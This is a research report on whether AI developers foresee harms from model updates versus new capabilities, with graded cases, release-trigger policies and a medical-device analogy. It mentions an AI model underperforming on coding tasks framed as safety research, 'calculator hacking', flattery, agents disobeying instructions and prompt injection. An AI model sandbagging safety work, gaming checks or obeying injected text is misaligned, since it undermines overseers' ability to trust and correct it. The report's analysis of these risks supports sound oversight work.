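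The harm from GPT-6.1 Astra counts as foreseen, with good preparation, but OpenAI never released the model to the public, so nobody can check the forecast against real use. The harm might have been smaller than OpenAI feared. The protection may also be incomplete, because shelving a release doesn't necessarily stop a company's own staff from using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment tests and close monitoring as safeguards for internal use.

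The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra miss some faults. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, did worse on some coding tasks when they were presented as safety research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no such gap. A developer can stop an update that does worse on its existing tests, but it needs another way to notice faults that none of those tests cover.

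## The two records compared and explained

No published study appears to compare how well developers foresee harm from updates with how well they foresee it from new capabilities. Williams and colleagues come closest, but they studied only updates. Other fields routinely compare predicted outcomes with actual ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2019 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission that stresses this practice. For AI releases, the only available comparison comes from grading individual cases, and the sample is small and uneven.

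### Company filings and later incidents

The largest check of companies' warnings against later incidents uses documents written for investors rather than forecasts made for a release. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorted risks into 24 types and checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk. A company had done so for 852 incidents, or about 45%. For half of the incidents, no company involved disclosed the risk type either before the incident or in its next filing.

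Recall depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk type for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Differences in how many risks each company lists explain only part of this gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, the figures were 54% and 29%.

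These filings are a weak guide to what developers expect from a release. A company may foresee a harm but leave it out of a filing because it wouldn't cost investors money. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Almost half of the confirmed matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which is too vague to suggest a test or a safeguard. The study doesn't separate incidents that followed an update from those that followed a new product.

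The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Large companies began listing many AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT appeared, so the fall may reflect longer lists as much as better foresight.

### Seventeen graded cases

The grades in this table are this report's own judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them. "Between" marks releases that changed a product's output, permissions or users too much to count as incremental updates, but that were not clearly new to the public.

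| Release and harm | Kind | Foresight | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023: fraud | Update | Foreseen | Partial |
| GPT-4o, April 2025: flattery | Update | Misjudged | Poor |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025: "white genocide" replies | Update | Missed | Poor |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025: antisemitic posts | Update | Missed | Poor |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4: calculator hacking | Update | Missed, then misjudged | Not graded |
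| Grok's edit button, December 2025: undressed photographs | Update | Misjudged | Poor |
| DALL·E 2, 2022: harmful pictures | New | Foreseen | Good |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022: child abuse images | New | Misjudged | Poor |
| ElevenLabs beta, 2023: abusive voice copies | New | Missed | Poor |
| Computer use, 2024: prompt injection | New | Foreseen | Partial |
| Operator, 2025: mistakes and prompt injection | New | Foreseen | Partial |
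| Sora 2, 2025: likenesses of real people | New | Misjudged | Partial |
| GPT-3, 2020: racist and sexual role-play | Between | Missed | Partial |
| GPT-4o, 2024: copying the user's voice | Between | Foreseen | Good |
| GPT-4o, 2024: emotional reliance | Between | Misjudged | Poor |
| GPT-4o images, 2025: fake receipts | Between | Misjudged | Partial |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025: prompt injection | Between | Foreseen | Partial |

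"Foreseen" is a generous grade here. For GPT-4 and prompt injection, the developer correctly predicted the kind and form of the harm but gave no estimate of its scale to check. The table omits GPT-2, o1, Voice Engine and GPT-6.1 Astra because no known harm followed from them. It also omits the hacking tests of July 2026 because they were not releases.

Among the 12 cases that are clearly one kind or the other, developers foresaw the harm from one of six updates and three of six new capabilities. That looks like a large difference, but chance could easily produce it. A Fisher exact test measures how easily. Suppose the kind of release made no difference, so that the four foreseen cases fell at random among the 12. There are 495 ways to choose four cases from 12, and the probability that exactly k of them are updates is:

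P(k) = C(6, k) × C(6, 4 − k) ÷ 495

Exactly one of the four foreseen cases can be an update in C(6, 1) × C(6, 3) = 6 × 20 = 120 ways, where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from six. The test adds up every result at least as unlikely as that one, which means no foreseen updates (15 ways), one (120), three (120) or four (15). The total is 270 of 495, so p = 0.55. Even if novelty had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. With six cases on each side, the test could detect only a very large gap, such as none against five.

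The doubtful cases matter more than the result of the test.

| Change to the count | Updates foreseen | New capabilities foreseen | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.55 |
| Count Grok's edit button as new | 1 of 5 | 3 of 7 | 0.58 |
| Grade GPT-4 on influence operations, which OpenAI partly misjudged | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.18 |
| Add Voice Engine and GPT-6.1 Astra as foreseen | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.59 |
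| Assign the "between" cases to make updates look worse | 1 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 0.05 |
| Assign them to make new capabilities look worse | 3 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 1.00 |

The comparison depends on how five debatable cases are sorted. One sorting makes updates look harder to foresee, with p just under 0.05, while the opposite sorting makes them look slightly easier. The cases are also not independent, since two rows come from the same GPT-4o release and three of the six updates are xAI's. Without xAI, the count is one of three updates against three of six new capabilities, so part of the apparent difference between kinds of release may be a difference between companies.

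### Updates that leave no record

The way these cases were selected distorts the comparison more than any single grade does. They became known because something went wrong or a developer published unusually detailed measurements, whereas a harmless update produces no news story, lawsuit or incident report.

Updates are also far more numerous. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that leading developers released a handful of new foundation models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times. Its analysis of 143 changelogs from five developers found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. These figures don't measure whether harm followed. The article also counts additions such as web search as updates, though some of these would be new permissions under this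 report's definitions.

Updates can look more surprising than new capabilities when only harmful releases are counted, but much less surprising when all releases are counted. To use invented totals, suppose developers had released 300 updates and six new capabilities, and only the 12 clear cases had done harm. Five of the six harmful updates were surprises (83%), compared with three of the six harmful new capabilities (50%). Among all releases, the rate for updates would fall to less than 2%, while the rate for new capabilities would still be 50%. Even if another 50 updates had caused surprises that nobody noticed, the rate for updates would be only about 18%. Updates could still cause more surprises in total because there are so many of them.

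Only one set of updates avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues examined four GPT-5-series models without choosing them for having caused trouble, and knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, calculator hacking. One in four is much higher than 2%, but a sample of four is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. They were also looking for misbehaviour, and most misbehaviour would never make the news.

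### Predictable models and unpredictable uses

The best-known explanation of why developers are surprised applies whether or not a release is new. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall performance is predictable but its specific abilities, uses and effects are not. They started from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, falls along a regular curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. A company can therefore estimate a larger model's overall performance fairly well before paying to train it.

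A particular ability can still appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

They also argued that developers can't test everything, because users can type anything. As an example, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should do. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the defendant's description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. A developer would have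 discovered this ability and its bias only by thinking to test for them.

Later research has complicated the claim that abilities appear suddenly, because some jumps come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 98%, its score on the whole problem jumps from 11% to 35% to 82%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that finer measurements can make progress more predictable. But it argues that people often care about the whole problem, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict that score from the smoother one. This seems right for safety, since a model that can do nine of the ten steps in making a weapon may do no harm until it can do the tenth.

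Specific abilities also remain hard to predict in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse at some point as models improved. Changing details such as the number of answer choices could turn a clean trend into an irregular one. Their data came from two existing sets of experiments, and they acknowledge that better methods may solve the problem. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that found abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict than others but "not entirely unpredictable".

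The forecasts by OpenAI and by Jones and colleagues showed that harmful behaviour is also partly predictable, as long as users' requests stay similar. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reworded each harmful request 25 times. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

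Sudden new abilities explain few of the surprises in the 17 cases. ElevenLabs knew its software could copy a voice, and xAI knew Grok could edit photographs. Calculator hacking comes closest to an ability or habit that appeared without warning, and it came from an update. Most of the other surprises concerned who would use a known ability, how many people would use it, or how the product would affect them. Ganguli and colleagues were right to stress uses and effects, but that half of their argument applies to old products as well as new ones.

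### Why the forecasts failed

#### Past use helps only if somebody measures it

In the 12 clear cases, forecasts for new capabilities were not clearly worse than forecasts for model updates, so a lack of past use doesn't seem to be the main cause of surprises. Past use does help developers forecast the harms they count, as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show. But before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had no baseline for flattery, even though it had past conversations, because it had no launch test for it.

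#### The kind of misuse is easier to name than its scale

People mostly misuse new media for old purposes such as fraud, sexual abuse and harassment, so a developer can name the likely kinds of misuse before anyone uses the product. Eight of the 17 rows involve misuse. The developer had named the kind of harm in six of them, but got its form or scale wrong in four of those six. The two exceptions are ElevenLabs, which appears to have published no forecast, and role-play with GPT-3. The GPT-3 case fits this explanation because a private story written with a machine has no close equivalent among older crimes.

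The scale of misuse is harder to foresee because it depends on how many people want to misuse a tool, how easy that is and whether they see others doing it. A developer can infer from the history of fraud that criminals will want a voice-cloning tool, but not how many of them will find it cheaper than their present methods. xAI, for example, named sexualised deepfakes as a risk but did not foresee a public craze for making them.

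#### Big launches get the attention

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) warned that frequent small updates could pose a risk if developers did not assess each one before release. Neglect could explain all five cases in the table where developers failed to foresee harm from an update, since a fairly simple test would probably have revealed the harm each time. For example, before adding the edit button, staff could have tested whether Grok would undress people in photographs.

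However, simple tests would also have helped with new capabilities. ElevenLabs could have tried copying a celebrity's voice, and OpenAI could have tried generating videos of famous dead people with Sora 2. Neglect therefore explains many failures, but this doesn't show that developers neglect updates more than new capabilities. Any test also looks simple once somebody knows which one to run, and a developer has to choose among thousands.

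#### Use can change without a release

Some surprises occur without a new release. The fake Biden call came a year after ElevenLabs opened its beta. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) observes that users discover new ways for AI systems to fail long after launch, and have found abilities in models that the developers did not expect. Google DeepMind's paper describes a more abrupt case, in which somebody outside a laboratory finds a technique that makes existing models much more capable. Users everywhere could then gain abilities that no safety test had covered, without any change by the developer.

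People's habits change more gradually. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described in other complex workplaces:

1. A new tool raises expectations of what its users can do.
2. The users develop private workarounds for its faults.
3. The workarounds hide those faults from managers, so everything seems to run smoothly.
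4. A situation arises that the workarounds can't handle, and people call the result human error.

In one of Allspaw's examples, programmers learn which parts of AI-written code to distrust, but they check less carefully as the volume grows and eventually let a security flaw through. The examples are plausible scenarios, not data. If the pattern is common, incident records will list the programmer's mistake as the cause, and nobody will check whether the AI developer's forecast failed.

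This also limits how long a forecast stays useful. Rates of misbehaviour varied so much within the life of a single model that Williams and colleagues thought the most recent conversations might support better forecasts than a long historical sample.

### Features that may matter more than novelty

The same 17 cases allow a rough check of whether other features separate surprises from harms that developers foresaw.

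| Feature | Foreseen when present | Foreseen when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly new capability, against clear update | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Went to most users of a very large service | 0 of 6 | 6 of 11 |
| Harmed people who had not used the product | 2 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Let the model act on other systems | 3 of 3 | 3 of 14 |
| Staff weakened or skipped a check, or users could turn it off | 0 of 3 | 6 of 14 |

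The number of people a change reaches looks like the most useful warning sign. Developers failed to foresee the harm in all six cases where a change went to most users of a very large service (three changes to Grok and three rows for GPT-4o). This makes sense because developers misjudge scale most often, and a rare harm becomes common when hundreds of millions of people can encounter it. But foresight may also partly determine reach, since developers that expect trouble often limit access, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. All six cases also come from two companies, and the features were easy to choose after seeing the outcomes.

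Tang, Zhang and Huang's *RiskLens* (2026) gives some indirect support to reach as an explanation. They trained a program to judge which past incidents are relevant to a new AI product. Of eight features, a match in type of technology counted most, followed by field of use and scale of operation. However, the program learned from GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the ranking shows what a language model rates as similar, not which features make a developer's forecast fail.

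Whether the harm fell on outsiders separates the cases less clearly, but larger studies suggest that it matters. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies never disclosed the risk type for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. Li and colleagues found that harm to outsiders came mostly from how somebody used the product, whereas harm to users came mostly from faults in the system's development. A developer that tests only the model's answers will therefore tend to find harm to its own customers rather than to outsiders. Outsiders also can't close an account or rate the product, so the developer may learn of their injuries late.

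Developers foresaw the harm from new permissions in all three cases. But they made nearly the same forecast each time, because all three cases concern prompt injection and two of the products were OpenAI's. Developers were much worse at predicting that later agents would disobey instructions.

In all three cases, a safeguard had been weakened and the harm surprised the developer: the flattering update, the unauthorised change to Grok and the removable filter on Stable Diffusion. Investigators look hardest for a weakened safeguard after something has gone wrong, so the link is probably weaker than these cases suggest. A weakened safeguard is still a practical warning sign, because a developer can check before launch whether a change affects a safeguard without having to guess what users will do.

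## Rules that review updates more lightly than new products

Most safety policies and laws for advanced AI require a full risk review of a new flagship model and less for later versions. A release trigger is the condition that requires a new review. Developers and governments mostly base these triggers on a model's capability or the computing power used to develop it. None of the main triggers depends on how many people a change will reach, though in the graded cases reach seemed to be the best sign that a developer would be surprised.

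### Company policies

Until February 2026 Anthropic used a trigger with numbers in it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, staff gave models a preliminary check. They went on to comprehensive tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested that way. Either of two changes was enough:

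- a rise of at least fourfold in effective compute
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the training method. A model trained with twice the computing power and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much fine-tuning improved a model. If a model was below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", although the official in charge of the policy could still order it.

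Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, rather than the last one it had released, so a series of small updates could still trigger a new test. For example, if four updates each raise effective compute by half, none comes near a fourfold rise on its own. But the total is about 3.4 times the starting point after three updates (1.5³) and 5.1 times after four (1.5⁴), so the fourth update passes the fourfold threshold and requires a comprehensive test.

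Anthropic originally set the interval at three months, then lengthened it to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that staff had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the company made the change to avoid rushed work. It had found that under the shorter interval, teams tested frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no compute threshold. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research. The policy gives no numerical definition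 of "significantly", so Anthropic decides which models meet these conditions.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes one argument for the rewrite. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Any company that decides for itself whether it has met a trigger faces the same temptation. The temptation is probably weaker now, because the new trigger leads only to a published analysis.

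OpenAI's trigger for testing is broader. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical dangers, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability could open new routes and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier. It also retests an existing model when a significant change in the conditions of its release, such as a major new feature, means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply.

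The framework also covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. That clause is a little circular, since a developer has to notice the gain before the rule requires it to run the tests. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

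All three companies first used increases in effective compute to decide when to test their models. OpenAI's 2023 framework set a test at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first version aimed for one at every sixfold increase. The spread suggests that nobody had much evidence for any particular number. Replacing the numbers with words such as "material" avoids false precision but makes it much harder for an outsider to show that a company broke its own rule.

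### Laws and official codes

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's practices under the Code. The Code's safety chapter, from July 2025, applies to models that could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

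A developer that has signed the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that could undermine that case include further training, access to additional tools and a material change in how people use the model. If the developer makes the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

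The Code also has a lighter route. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already gone through the full assessment, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

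The developer can then skip some of the most demanding work, including outside evaluation. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk. The second condition excludes most flagship successors because they usually score higher, so the route seems better suited to smaller or retuned versions.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines deal with companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company takes on the legal duties of a model's provider if:

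Compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

A company that doesn't know how much compute went into training the original model uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute, and someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, because the Commission treats that developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

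California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each of these large developers to explain in a published framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet this law.

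In the United States, the trigger for federal review depends only on a model's hacking ability. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of this ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order's section on this process cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

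Outsiders can't check how the threshold works. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. Six AI companies signed a separate accord in September, also voluntary, that concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

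| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Effective compute at least 4 times that of the last fully tested model, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work | Comprehensive capability tests |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those with published risk analyses, or an internal model with significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Published analysis, within 30 days for internal models |
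| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any frontier model for external release; an agent that substantially advances the frontier; changed release conditions that make earlier findings inapplicable; an update with unexpectedly large capability gains | Capability tests, then a review of safeguards if a threshold is reached |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First external release; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Risk assessment |
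| EU Code, July 2025 | Market release; later, reason to believe that the case for accepting the risks is materially undermined | Full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Another company's modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | That company takes on a provider's duties |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Transparency report, before or at release |
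| US order, June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

### Two changes tested against the rules

The table applies today's rules, and Anthropic's earlier one, to two hypothetical changes, assuming that each model is large enough for the rule to cover it. In the first, a developer retunes its chatbot with a new reward for pleasing users, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version takes almost no extra computing power and is no better at any dangerous task. In the second, a developer gives a two-year-old model permission to read and send its users' e-mail, without changing the model's weights.

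| Rule | Retuned chatbot | Old model with e-mail access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier policy | Only if six months of tuning had accumulated | Only if six months of tuning had accumulated |
| Anthropic's current policy | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI | Probably not | Yes, if the earlier findings no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind | Probably not | Perhaps, if access counts as a new capability |
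| EU Code | Perhaps | Yes, if the change is material |
| Commission guidelines | No | No |
| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's definition | Depends on the developer's definition |
| US order | No | Probably not |

No rule clearly calls for a review of the chatbot. The EU Code comes closest, because it considers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities and lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A developer could still argue that flattery falls well short of harmful manipulation. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the same update would have needed comprehensive tests in the seventh month after the last round, but not in the fifth.

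The rules cover e-mail access better, but only the two that mention changes around the model. The others apply to changes in training or in the model's own abilities, and e-mail access changes neither. Anthropic would have to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in its last Risk Report, but a new permission doesn't necessarily change a safeguard, and the company can usually report after making the change.

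A review also covers only the risks it is designed to assess. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it could pass a sound assessment of that risk. Companies do run other tests, and Anthropic states that it addresses risks outside its policy through its usage rules and its research on social effects. But whether an update gets a fresh look at those risks depends on the company's habits rather than on the rule that triggers a review.

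### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

American medical devices offer the longest record of what happens when regulators review a product by comparing it with an earlier one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this since 1976 under a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. Before selling most medium-risk devices, a company must show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also meet one of these conditions:

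- It has the same technological characteristics.
- Its characteristics differ but raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's evidence shows that it is at least as safe and effective.

The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, normally need full approval, which requires the company to provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. That usually means clinical trials, which most 510(k) applications don't include. In a 1996 case, the US Supreme Court cited averages of 20 hours for an equivalence review and 1,200 hours for a full one.

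Updates to a company's own device follow a similar rule. The company must apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Otherwise, the company records its reasoning and keeps selling the device. The company makes this judgement first, as an AI developer does under SB 53, but FDA inspectors can later ask to see that record.

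A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub against each other, through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of the earliest metal-on-metal hips in that chain had needed replacement more often than other designs. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one of them. By then, British data showed that roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

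### What the recall studies found

The first widely cited count made the equivalence route, 510(k), look dangerous. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), and only 21 (19%) had full approval.

But far more devices go through 510(k). Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted the devices as well as the recalls. Between 2008 and 2017, 28,246 devices were cleared through 510(k) and 310 received full approval. Companies later recalled 3,012 (10.7%) of the cleared devices and 84 (27.1%) of the approved ones. Devices cleared through 510(k) therefore accounted for most of the recalls, even though each was less likely to be recalled. Similarly, AI updates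 may cause most of the surprises even if each update is less likely to cause one than a new product is.

Neither study shows whether lighter review makes devices less safe. The FDA requires full approval for the most dangerous devices, and a fault in a defibrillator is more likely to lead to a recall than a fault in a thermometer. A fair test would compare similar devices that went through different reviews, but very few exist because the FDA assigns reviews by risk. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Many end with a repair or a new warning label, and a company that watches its products closely may issue more of them.

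In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) asked a narrower question that bears more directly on updates, which is whether new devices tend to share their predecessors' problems. They studied 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices without Class I recalls to have a device with such a recall among their predecessors (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

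That does not mean that 44% of devices built on a recalled predecessor fail, because the study worked backwards from the failures. The ratio implies that about 7% of the comparison devices had a recalled predicate. Suppose that 1% of all devices have a Class I recall, and take 10,000 of them:

| | Recalled predicate | No recalled predicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later recalled | 44 | 56 | 100 |
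| Not recalled | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |

On these figures, a device with a recalled predicate has about a 6% chance of a serious recall (44 of 737), against 0.6% for other devices. A recalled predicate does indicate higher risk, but about 94% of the devices that have one would not have a serious recall.

The link has other possible explanations besides inheritance. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators and drug pumps, fail dangerously more often than others, and their predicates tend to be devices of the same kind. The same company may have made both the device and its predicate, with the same weak quality control. A recall can also result from one bad batch rather than a design flaw. Matching the devices may have removed some of these effects but probably not all.

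Still, a company can name a recalled device as its predicate. The device stays eligible unless the FDA has forced it off the market or a court has ruled against it, and most companies recall products voluntarily. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* that the 510(k) process generally couldn't establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the process, and in 2023 proposed guidance that encourages companies to avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

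### Changes approved in advance

The ordinary rule for updates suits software badly, because a company may want to retrain an AI device every few months. Congress therefore let the FDA approve some changes before anyone makes them, in a law passed in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finished two years later, calls the arrangement a predetermined change control plan. It has three parts:

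1. The company describes each planned change.
2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, with the scores the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and together.

The maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays could get approval to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of cases in a fixed set of images. If the retrained program finds 96%, the company can release it without asking again, but the plan wouldn't allow it to release a version that finds 93%. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new intended use and need a new application.

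The law also limits how far devices can drift from the original through a long chain of comparisons. Another company that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under the plan. If each new version could be 5% worse than the last on some measure of risk, the tenth would be about 63% worse than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If each had to be within 5% of the original instead, the second would already fail because it would be about 10% worse.

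These plans are too new to have a recall record like the one for 510(k) as a whole, but recalls of AI devices suggest that problems tend to appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI models

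The EU Code's "similarly safe" route works much like substantial equivalence and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on the earlier version having been assessed correctly. For example, finding that OpenAI's April 2025 update was similar to the previous version would have offered little reassurance if the previous version was already harming some users.

The analogy with medical devices is weakest on intended use. An artificial hip has one intended use, and the FDA can require a new hip to share it. People use a general chatbot for help with tax returns, grief and computer code, and the mix shifts without any decision by the developer. Requiring "the same intended use" would exclude almost no chatbot updates. The requirement might work for a narrower product, such as an AI system that only sorts insurance claims.

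A developer may update a chatbot many times during the life of one hip implant design, so a review of several months before each change would be impractical. But OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while a patient with a faulty hip implant needs surgery. Lighter review before release is easier to defend when a developer can undo a change that quickly. This argument doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because their release, like an implant, can't easily be undone.

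An FDA reviewer can reject a device maker's claim of equivalence, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own claims. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and recall notices identify the product. These records let Kadakia and colleagues follow a fault from one generation of devices to the next. AI incident records seldom include the model version, so nobody could yet repeat their study for chatbots.

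## What should trigger a staged release

After testing a system and publishing its reports, a developer still has to choose whether to release the system to everyone at once or to a few people first. The right choice depends on what the developer wants the delay to achieve.

### Information and time

A developer can stage a release to learn about harms that nobody foresaw, or to give people time to prepare for a harm it did foresee. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, contrasts two models that developers at first kept from the public. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 as a general precaution, because it didn't know what effects the model would have. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in nearly all software.

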